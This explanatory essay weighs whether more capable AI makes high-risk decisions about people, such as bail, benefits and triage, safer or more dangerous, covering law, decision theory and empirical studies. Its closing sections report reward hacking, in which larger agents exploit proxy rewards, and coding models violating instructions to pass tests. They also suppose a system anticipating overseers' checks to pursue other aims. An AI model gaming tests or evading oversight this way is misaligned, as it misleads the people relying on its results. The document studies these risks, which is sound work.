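# Whether more capable AI would make high-risk decisions about people safer or more dangerous

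## What counts as a high-risk decision, a more capable system and a safer outcome

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a benefit payment or a hospital bed, whom the police or the courts detain, and whom an army attacks. These systems have become much more capable within a few years, and researchers disagree about how this will affect such decisions. Some expect fewer mistakes than human officials or today's software make. Others expect more harm, because institutions will hand more decisions, and more serious ones, to systems whose errors fewer people notice. A third group thinks the outcome depends little on capability and more on the goal an institution gives the system and the checks it keeps in place.

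A high-risk decision is one that strongly affects an individual's health, liberty, income, opportunities or life. Capability means how well a system performs demanding tasks in general, as measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). A high benchmark score alone is not evidence about a system's aims.

Suppose a person with diabetes has vomited all evening, is breathing fast, and at two in the morning asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital. The chatbot has to answer before anyone knows the cause. If it is diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without treatment, the person should go at once. If it is a stomach bug, going means a lost night's sleep, perhaps a large bill, and taking up the time of a nurse whom somebody else needed. Advice to see a doctor within a day or two is sensible for a stomach bug but a dangerous error for ketoacidosis. *High-Stakes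 Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) recounts research that documented this error in a consumer health chatbot.

### Where the law draws the line

*Annex III* of the EU AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, lists decisions in eight areas that are subject to special rules.

| Area | Main uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; sorting them by sensitive traits; reading emotions |
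| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Admission; marking; choosing a level of schooling; watching for cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering applications; evaluating candidates; promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring |
| Essential services | Public benefits, including health care; credit scores; life and health insurance; emergency calls and emergency patient triage |
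| Law enforcement | Risk of offending or of becoming a victim; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; profiling |
| Migration and borders | Risk assessment of entrants; asylum, visa and residence applications; identification |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to apply the law to facts; influencing votes |

The list explicitly includes triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Its entries on utilities and elections fall outside the definition of a high-risk decision above because they concern whole populations more than individuals. Military targeting fits the definition but is not on the list.

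A system falls under the list because of its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, state that human involvement cannot change that purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label by requiring a person to sign off. Human involvement can only help show that a system qualifies for an exemption, for instance because it does narrow procedural or preparatory work. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption. The Commission would also treat several components, including linked AI agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The high-risk label imposes duties, including accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight, but does not ban the system.

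Those duties have not yet begun. A law amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before they were due to start, according to the National Law Review. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the duty to report serious incidents moves to the same dates. The Act will therefore produce no compulsory record of serious incidents with high-risk systems before December 2027, which will make it harder to learn how often these systems go wrong.

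The Act deals with general capability separately, through rules for general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Heavier obligations apply to models with "systemic risk", a category based on a model's capabilities and the reach of its effects. Latvijas Banka notes that providers of those models use a different incident form, and the European Union restates in the recitals to the amending law that only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. A simple machine-learned score used to rank benefit claimants can therefore be high-risk, while a far more capable model not intended for such a use is not.

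Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States in 2024 but repealed it weeks before it was due to take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to "consequential decisions" made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services, but not in policing or the courts. It covers tools whose output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the outcome. Businesses that use these tools must give notice beforehand, explain an adverse outcome within thirty days, and offer to correct wrong data. They must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not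 default to the system's output.

Colorado's new AI law drops the old law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) mentions a pending legal challenge by xAI, an AI developer, which may delay the new law's start date.

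The case of the patient at two in the morning is hard to classify under both laws. A hospital's triage software belongs on the European list of high-risk uses. A general chatbot that happens to receive a medical question is harder to place, and much depends on how its maker markets it. According to the law firm William Fry in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough on its own if the marketing promotes the high-risk use. Colorado exempts a chatbot that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions, provided that its use policy forbids them. It also exempts hospitals and other bodies covered by the federal health privacy law from most of the duties, except for employment decisions and some disclosures about financial assistance. Neither law uses a system's score on a general benchmark to determine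 whether the rules for high-risk decisions apply.

### Three kinds of system

People who argue about "AI decisions" often mean different kinds of system. The oldest is the statistical risk score, a formula that analysts fit to past cases. It takes a fixed set of recorded facts, such as age, income and missed payments, and returns a number for the chance of some event, such as default or a new arrest. The formula can predict only what is in the records, which may be a proxy target, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters. For example, a hospital that cares about health need may use a score that predicts health spending. Some scores may fall outside the European rules. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), software counts as an AI system only if it infers from its input how to generate its output. A points table whose weights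 an official set by hand may not meet that definition, even if it sorts the same benefit claims as a fitted formula.

A language model is trained on very large amounts of text. It can process a case described in ordinary prose, including details that don't fit on a form, and it produces a written answer. A user can ask the same model for a probability, a recommended action or reasons, and because each can be a separate request, the answers may not agree. Most of the debate about "more capable AI" concerns language models, since general benchmarks mainly compare them.

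Decision models, a newer type, return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as approve, refuse or refer, in one step. Companies have sold them since 2026 for fast automated decisions, and auditors have started to test them. The probabilities make it easy to set a cut-off, but because the models write no text, reviewers have no written reasons to check.

"Better" means something different for a credit score than for a language model. When a lender improves a credit score with cleaner data, the improvement is limited to that score. A new language model may improve at mathematics, programming and medical examinations all at once, but somebody still has to check whether it also got better at interpreting a frightened person's description of symptoms.

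### A probability and a judgement of costs

Any decision under uncertainty combines a probability with a judgement about how bad each possible error would be. When a patient asks for advice, the probability is how likely they are to need emergency care, and the judgement is how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send somebody to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues build their analysis on this division, which comes from decision theory and has a long history in medicine. Two doctors can agree on the probability and still give different advice because they weigh the two errors differently.

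The rule that joins the ingredients is short. Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_FN the cost of missing one (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive), each measured against the right decision. Sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the trip is wasted only if there is no emergency. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Referral is the cheaper choice once p rises above the point where the two are equal, which is the decision threshold:

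t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold t depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless trip, t = 1 / (1 + 10), and the patient should go whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If the needless trip were ten times as bad as the missed emergency, the patient should go only when the chance exceeds 10 in 11.

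The ratio can change the decision even when the medical estimate stays the same. In an invented example, 100 patients each have a 15 per cent chance of an emergency. Sending them all produces 85 needless trips, and sending none leaves 15 emergencies at home. If one missed emergency counts as much as ten needless trips, the 15 misses count as much as 150 needless trips, so everybody should go. If one miss counts as much as five needless trips, the 15 misses count as much as only 75, so everybody should stay at home.

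Diagnostic skill cannot determine the right ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of an unnecessary referral. Yamin and colleagues observe that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public payer may each reasonably want a different ratio. A system that gives advice without an explicit ratio still behaves as if it had one, and an outsider can estimate it by comparing the system's stated probabilities with its recommendations. If the system refers patients at a stated risk of 10 per cent and keeps them at home at 8 per cent, it is treating a missed case as about ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

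This matters for the main dispute because a bad outcome can have two different causes. A more capable system may help if the current one cannot recognise an emergency, but if it recognises the emergency and applies the wrong threshold, the remedy is to change the threshold. Someone who sees only the final advice cannot tell which of these went wrong.

### Ranking well and stating honest odds

Two measurements describe the quality of the probabilities. One is ranking accuracy, or AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a system scores a random true case above a random false one. For example, an AUC of 0.9 means that a random patient who needed emergency care would score higher than a random patient who did not in nine out of ten such pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

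Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated system gives patients a 20 per cent chance of an emergency, about one in five of them has one.

A system can have a high AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. A system that orders patients perfectly but always states a third of the true risk has an AUC of 1, because dividing every number by three doesn't change the order. But it assigns 5 per cent to a patient whose real risk is 15 per cent, and a clinic that applies the 1-in-11 threshold will keep that patient at home. A system that gives every patient the average risk of the whole group is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and it is useless for deciding who should go first.

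The threshold formula needs calibrated probabilities, but published results often report only the AUC. The language models that Yamin and colleagues tested ranked emergency cases well, but most of them stated poorly calibrated probabilities. A hospital can partly correct for this by using a sample of its own reviewed cases to find the cut-off that works best for the ratio it wants. For the system that states a third of the true risk, the right cut-off would be about 3 per cent instead of 9. The cut-off stays valid only while the relation between stated and real risk is stable, so the hospital would need to check it again after a new model version or a change in the mix of patients.

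### Counting the harm

Better probabilities make an outcome safer only if less harm reaches people. A simple identity keeps the account:

H = N × e × (1 − c) × s

H is total harm, N the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that somebody corrects before they do damage, and s the average harm from each wrong decision that isn't corrected in time. The identity is true by definition and predicts nothing, but it helps keep an argument about one factor from being mistaken for an argument about total harm. With the same model, c may be close to zero for the patient alone at night but could be much higher in a hospital, where a nurse sees the patient and can overrule the software.

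The figures below are invented, with s set to 1 so that harm equals the number of uncaught errors.

| Case | Decisions (N) | Share wrong (e) | Share of errors caught (c) | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| Newer system | 10,000 | 4% | 20% | 320 |
| Newer system, wider use | 20,000 | 4% | 20% | 640 |

The newer system makes fewer than half as many errors as the older one, but its reviewers catch a smaller share of them, so uncaught errors fall only from 500 to 320. Once its owner doubles the number of decisions, uncaught errors rise to 640, more than the original 500.

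People were probably making the additional 10,000 decisions before the newer system took them over, and their uncaught errors belong in the old total, so the last row alone doesn't show that the newer system has made things worse. If those people let through 500 errors, the old total was 1,000 and the newer system is a clear improvement. If they let through only 100, the old total was 600 and harm has gone up. The break-even point is 140. We can therefore learn little about safety from an AI system's error rate without the human baseline, which is the measured performance of the people who make the decision now.

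Sometimes an AI system fills a role that nobody held before. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at two in the morning might otherwise have gone to hospital, rung a relative or gone back to bed. The fair comparison is then with what people in that position do without the chatbot, which is harder to measure than a doctor's error rate.

A single value for s can also mislead. Suppose a system makes 400 errors before anyone catches any, and a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless trip. If 300 of the errors are needless trips and 100 are missed emergencies, the harm equals 1,300 needless trips. If 100 are needless trips and 300 are missed emergencies, it equals 3,100. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a new model can have a lower e and still do more harm if a larger share of its errors are of the worse kind.

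Averages also don't show whether errors fall on the same people. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one good applicant in 100,000 is wrongly rejected by all five. If all five use the same system and it treats an application the same way each time, one in ten is. Each employer's error rate and the total number of wrong rejections are unchanged, but many more good applicants are turned away by every employer. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many institutions making decisions with the same or very similar systems. The identity misses the extra harm of repeated rejection unless s reflects that a fifth wrong rejection hurts more than the first.

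Those who expect safer decisions claim that more capable systems will err less often than the human baseline (a lower e), by enough to outweigh any changes in the other factors. Those who expect greater harm can accept that e will fall, but they argue that this changes the other factors. Managers hand over more decisions once they trust a system (N rises), reviewers who seldom find a mistake stop looking for one (c falls), and institutions start using the system for decisions where an error does more harm (s rises).

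Some people think capability doesn't determine whether outcomes are safer, because it doesn't fix any of the four quantities. What counts as an error depends on the target someone chose and the relative weight they gave to each type of error. The share caught depends on whether reviewers have time and authority. Managers choose N, and s depends partly on whether the person affected can appeal before the damage is done. On this view, two hospitals could install the same model and harm could fall in one and rise in the other.

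## The case that more capable AI would decide better

People often make high-risk decisions badly, and the case for expecting more capable AI to make safer ones starts there. Supporters argue that statistical prediction can already improve on human judgment, that language models can handle cases where older automation failed, and that an institution can test and correct software far more thoroughly than it can its staff. Accepting the first claim does not require accepting the other two.

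### Error and noise in human decisions

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared predictions that professionals make by combining information about a case in their heads (clinical prediction) with predictions made by a fixed rule or formula (mechanical prediction). *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found the mechanical method about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The formula did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did so in 6 to 16 per cent. Other reviews suggest that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it.

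Courts show a similar weakness. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted in the late 1970s whether 960 defendants would reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes was about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation.

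People also judge the same case differently from one another, and the same person may judge it differently at different times. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. In one example, underwriters at an insurance company independently set premiums for the same five invented customers. The typical gap between two underwriters was 55 per cent, about five times what most executives at the company had expected. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in New York City, where chance largely determines which judge hears a case, the pretrial release rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher for the most lenient fifth of judges than for the strictest fifth. They also cite a finding that Louisiana judges imposed sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

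Noise adds to error in a way that a short formula captures. For repeated judgements of the same quantity, the mean squared error (MSE) is

MSE = B² + σ²

where B is the bias, the average amount by which the judgements miss in one direction, and σ is the noise, their standard deviation around their own average. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30 per cent, and judges put it at 40 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The mean squared error is 10² + 10² = 200. A formula that simply copied the judges' average would repeat their bias but have no scatter, so its error would be 100. On this arithmetic, a machine that learned nothing except how judges usually decide would still make better estimates than the judges do.

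The same arithmetic also supports using committees. The average of four independent judgements has half the noise of one, which reduces the error to 10² + 5² = 125. That is three quarters of the improvement that the formula achieves, and it requires no software. Supporters of automation can answer that no court will pay for four judges at every hearing, while a formula costs almost nothing per case. This is a fair point about cost, but the research on noise still supports consistent procedures in general, of which AI is only one.

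The older literature is also not good evidence that a sophisticated system beats a simple one, only that some rule beats unaided judgement. Most of the formulas studied were simple, and reviewers found that the choice of formula mattered less than whether people used one at all.

### The New York bail study

The best-known attempt to measure how much machine prediction could improve a high-risk decision concerns bail. In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on predicting how the defendant would behave if released, and for those who are released, the court later learns whether the prediction was right.

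Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published their study in 2018, using records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Their model added together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, a method called gradient boosting. It used only information the judge had at the hearing, such as the charge and the defendant's record, and left out race. The researchers trained it on released defendants to estimate the chance that a person would fail to appear in court, then tested it on cases it had not seen. They chose failure to appear because it was the only legal basis for the release decision in the city's non-felony cases, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance.

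Judges released many people whom the model rated as very risky and jailed others whom it rated as low risk. They released 48.5 per cent of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear in court.

Comparing the model with the judges is hard because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the outcomes that the tool is meant to predict. The missing outcomes would matter less if judges jailed people at random. But judges see things that no record contains, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If they use such signs well, the people they jail are riskier than released people with identical records, and a model trained on released defendants will underestimate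 the risk of the jailed ones.

One way Kleinberg and his colleagues avoided guessing whether jailed defendants would have missed court was to compare lenient and strict judges. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so their caseloads are comparable. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss their court date, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 14 do. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and has the model pick the 10 riskiest to jail. If 7 of those 10 missed court, then 11 of the remaining 80 did. The model would therefore jail as many people as the strict judge, with 11 missed appearances instead of 14. In the real data, too, the model chose the additional people to jail better than the stricter judges did.

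This comparison can test jailing more defendants, but not releasing those whom even the lenient judges detained. To simulate replacing all the judges' decisions, the team had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, ranking everyone by predicted risk would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no rise in failures to appear. The gains shrank but did not disappear when the team assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

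People usually quote those two percentages from the study, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the comparison between judges. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method for filling in such outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. Following its predictions led to better results than the judges' actual decisions did, much as the formula for noise implies. At least part of the judges' error was therefore inconsistency, which could be reduced without better information about defendants.

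Other work has confirmed the direction of the bail study's result but is more cautious about its size. According to *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* in Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This estimate is consistent with the bail study, but it doesn't show how well the other judges do.

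Ludwig and Mullainathan cite evidence that judges hold Black defendants to a higher standard. Among defendants whom judges were only just willing to release, Black defendants were re-arrested less often than white ones. The 2018 simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities and failures to appear at the same time. But later estimates from New York City found that a sophisticated machine-learning algorithm discriminated against Black defendants, even though its training data did not include race. An algorithm could have a lower overall error rate in either case, so fairness needs a separate test.

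### From a simulated gain to a real one

The simulation assumed that the court would follow the model's recommendations, but in practice judges can reject them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such bail decisions and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those overrides were no better than chance. A court that uses a good model but lets judges overrule it may therefore get only part of the simulated gain.

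Supporters of automation can read this as a reason to restrict overrides. However, the remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. If a court could identify these judges in advance, it would do better by letting only them override the algorithm than by letting every judge or no judge do so.

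Deployed tools have also been much worse than the one in the study. Ludwig and Mullainathan write that algorithms in criminal justice often helped less than people expected and in many cases did harm. Some predicted no better than the judges whose errors they were supposed to correct. They blame poor design. Developers ignored information and goals that judges have but the data leave out, or did not study how judges would respond to a score, and the law gave them little reason to take more care. Ludwig and Mullainathan remain cautiously optimistic because they think better design can avoid these faults.

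More capable AI might easily improve on some of the risk scores that courts already use. US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial risk score, for more than a million defendants. It uses more than 130 variables, which its maker has not disclosed, yet according to *Psychological AI* it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The same article describes an alternative that selects a few useful facts, fits a formula to them, and rounds the weights so that a person can add them up. In 2017, Jongbin Jung and colleagues found that simple rules of this kind outperformed judges in pretrial release decisions and did about as well as a complex machine-learning model.

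That result weakens the argument for more capable AI more than it weakens the argument for automation. If a points table on an index card matches the complex model, a court that wants fewer mistakes should compare any new system with the card, because a system that beats the average judge may still be no better than the card. However, the card can use only the information that somebody thought to put on it.

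### Cases that do not fit a form

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started the debate about clinical and mechanical prediction in the 1950s, gave a famous example of this weakness. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Supporters of more capable AI see the same problem, on a large scale, in the failures of older automation. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud with the help of a crude risk score. Australia's Robodebt scheme assigned false debts to welfare recipients because it assumed that they earned their annual income evenly over the year. A system that could read a claimant's letters and payslips might have detected that this assumption was wrong.

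In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, applies this argument to the law. He writes that the law aims to treat people impartially, but real situations are too varied for legislators to reduce it to a mechanical procedure. They therefore rely on vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which people must interpret, often with bias or favouritism. Ordinary software could not interpret such standards. According to Amodei, AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way".

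Amodei suggests that AI could advise judges rather than replace them, and could monitor courts and police for violations of basic rights. He also imagines a system that helps people get every public benefit they are legally entitled to. This would address errors that rarely appear in any record, such as when someone never makes a claim because the form is too difficult. He calls these ideas vague and possibly utopian, and says he is less confident in them than in his predictions about biology and medicine.

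Some lawyers share this hope. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *What Role Will AI Play in Transforming Justice Systems?*, Jen Leonard and Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, discuss Amodei's essay. The association lists among its conclusions that courts can use AI to promote impartiality and transparency.

Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal information and software, has published a reply to Amodei arguing that impartiality does not guarantee justice. Its example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, the lawyer who won it, had to challenge decades of precedent. A system that applied those precedents with perfect consistency would have upheld segregation. Defenders of Amodei's view could answer that few decisions resemble *Brown*.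 Most people seeking bail or claiming benefits want an official to apply the existing rules correctly to their circumstances, and a system can help with that while judges keep the power to change the rules. This answer works only if somebody notices when a case that looks routine challenges the rule itself.

Access to the whole file may not improve decisions. Human experts have always had that access, and Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included a clinical interview. The judges who overrode the bail algorithm presumably thought they had found a rare fact that justified doing so, and most of them were wrong. A language model that reads everything could make the same mistake by giving weight to a vivid but irrelevant detail. Its answer can also change with the wording of a file, whereas a formula always gives the same output for the same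 facts. Supporters reply that tests can answer these questions about performance before the system decides about anyone.

### Testing before use

An institution can run a model on thousands of old or invented cases and examine every answer. It can also run a counterfactual audit, changing one personal attribute in a file, such as the applicant's sex, to see whether the decision changes. The institution can give the model the second version with no record of the first, whereas a judge would probably recognise the file and realise it was a test.

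Large tests also put an upper limit on a system's likely error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when e ≈ 3/n. A system that makes no errors in 3,000 representative cases therefore has, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below about 0.1 per cent. It is harder to establish such a limit for an official, because few officials will ever have 3,000 of their decisions checked against a known right answer.

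AI is also easier to correct than people are. If a hospital network finds that its software misses a certain kind of emergency, it can change the model or lower the decision threshold at every site on the same day. To change the habits of several thousand nurses, it would have to retrain them and hope that the training lasts. Ludwig and Mullainathan write, "It is easier to improve fragile algorithms than fallible decision-makers." Amodei adds that researchers may one day be able to look inside a model for hidden biases, which nobody can do with a person.

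The test has to include the cases where errors matter most, and those may be rare. If one case in 100 is an emergency, a set of 3,000 contains only about 30. By the same calculation, a system that catches all 30 could still miss up to about 10 per cent of all emergencies. Institutions can fix this by adding many more emergencies to the test when past cases have clear outcomes.

In many bail cases, a court can't mark a model's answer as right or wrong because the defendant spent the whole period in jail, and no one knows what they would have done if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* notes that the court can then only compare the model with the human decision it is meant to improve. Supporters can respond that courts can't evaluate their judges in these cases either. Software at least permits a careful trial, in which a court releases some borderline defendants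 whom it would otherwise have jailed and records what happens.

Whether anyone runs such tests depends on the people who build and buy the system. Ludwig and Mullainathan are optimistic that algorithms are easier to diagnose and fix, provided that regulators do their job well, but they think existing rules give developers and buyers weak incentives to find faults. Outsiders could in principle examine COMPAS far more closely than a judge's mind, but its maker has kept the variables secret while courts have used it on more than a million people.

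## The case that greater capability magnifies harm

People who expect greater capability to magnify harm make at least five arguments, most of which are compatible with better systems making fewer mistakes. Institutions may give better systems more decisions, and more serious ones. A system with a badly chosen goal may do more damage the better it is at reaching that goal. The remaining errors may be harder for reviewers to spot, and they may recur wherever the same system is used. A system that can predict what its overseers will check could pursue aims they do not share. Each argument has its own premise, so it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

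### More decisions, and graver ones

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) predicts that companies will use AI for work it cannot do reliably. Software can run all day without pay raises, so a company may prefer it even where people would do the job better. Managers may also believe exaggerated claims about what it can do. Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, points to the models that already screen tenants and job applicants.

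Competition may also push institutions to let AI make decisions that their own managers would rather keep. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to a rival that gives AI more control, and that governments face similar pressure from one another.

Total harm from AI decisions rises only if the number or seriousness of those decisions grows faster than uncaught errors per decision fall. Even then, giving AI more work reduces harm overall if it lets through fewer errors than the people who did that work before.

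This reply doesn't cover decisions that nobody made before. Carlini observes that authorities don't pursue most minor offences because enforcement takes expensive staff time. Suppose an agency used to investigate 20,000 people a year and wrongly accused 5 per cent of them, or 1,000 people. It then buys a system that wrongly accuses only one person in 5,000, and uses it to check 50 million people. The rate of false accusations is 250 times lower, but the agency now wrongly accuses 10,000 people.

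### A wrong goal, pursued well

An institution usually gives an AI system a goal it can measure, and that goal leaves out some of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model to show when this omission does harm. In the model, a designer wants more of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The designer gives the system a proxy goal that covers only some of these features, and the system then shifts resources step by step to score higher on that goal.

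Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. As long as one is above its minimum, the agent can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss must outweigh the gain. For every level of value u, the possible states of the world worth at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete goal eventually takes the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, the theorem gives no such guarantee. The condition tends to hold when there are diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of a good is worth less than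 the last.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The same calculation can be applied to a hypothetical benefits office that cares about speed, low cost, accuracy in unusual cases and ease of appeal. True value is the sum of the scores on these four goals. Because resources are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The office tells its system to maximise speed and low cost, which are easy to measure.

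| Stage | Speed and low cost (each) | Accuracy in unusual cases and ease of appeal (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimisation | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Complete optimisation | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage, so managers who look only at speed and cost see steady progress. True value rises from 16 to 20, then falls below where it began. A weak system that gets no further than the second row is better for claimants than a perfect one. The decline stops at 14.1 only because no score in this example can go below zero.

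Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model avoid the damage. The first is to have the agent leave the omitted features as they are. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is to stop treating the goal as fixed and have people keep revising it to cover whatever matters most at the time. In the example, the office would change the goal once all four scores reached 5. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react, but a more capable system may leave them less time.

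Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for the same pattern in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They wrote nine slightly wrong "proxy" rewards for four simulations (road traffic, a COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and an Atari game), then made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. In five of the nine cases, larger agents scored higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true one, and in four of these five the true reward fell abruptly at a certain size.

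One of the abrupt cases involved cars joining a motorway. The agents were meant to keep the average journey short, but they were rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with small networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the others a little. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so motorway traffic kept moving fast and the stopped car never arrived. Tests on the smaller agents would have given little warning of this. Pan and colleagues also tried several automatic detectors for such behaviour, but each had an AUC below 0.6 on at least one of five tasks, which is not much better than guessing.

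Most of the wrong rewards were reasonable stand-ins that correlated positively with the true goal. In four of the nine cases, larger agents did no harm to the true goal. One version of the Atari game rewarded agents for surviving without shooting, and larger agents also scored more points, which was the true goal.

The insulin case is less clear. Agents were rewarded for reducing the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger agents reduced it further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the true goal to be lowering the expected cost to a patient with little money. A patient with good insurance could reasonably call the same treatment a success.

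### Tests in language models

These agents were networks trained on one narrow task, with no way to find out what the designers meant. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be able to infer the intention behind a badly worded goal. This is the strongest reply to the argument, and researchers have tested it mainly on programming tasks.

*SpecBench* (2026) supports the reply. It measured the gap between how well coding agents satisfied the tests they could see and how well they met the full specification. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, apparently because stronger models were better at inferring what the tests were for. Even the strongest models still showed some gap.

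*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by contrast, found that more capable models generally violated instructions more often to pass tests. The tests in its programming tasks contradicted the instructions, so a program that followed the instructions would fail. GPT-5, the best performer in the experiment, passed by violating the instructions in 54 per cent of cases on one set of tasks. But newer and more capable Claude models did this less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

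The difference between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. An agent can pass the tests in *SpecBench* by doing what the user wanted, and better models are more likely to manage this. It can pass those in *ImpossibleBench* only by cheating, which better models are also more likely to do. If the same holds for decisions about people, a more capable system would be more dangerous in an agency that sets impossible targets, such as recovering a fixed sum from benefit fraud when there is less fraud than that to find.

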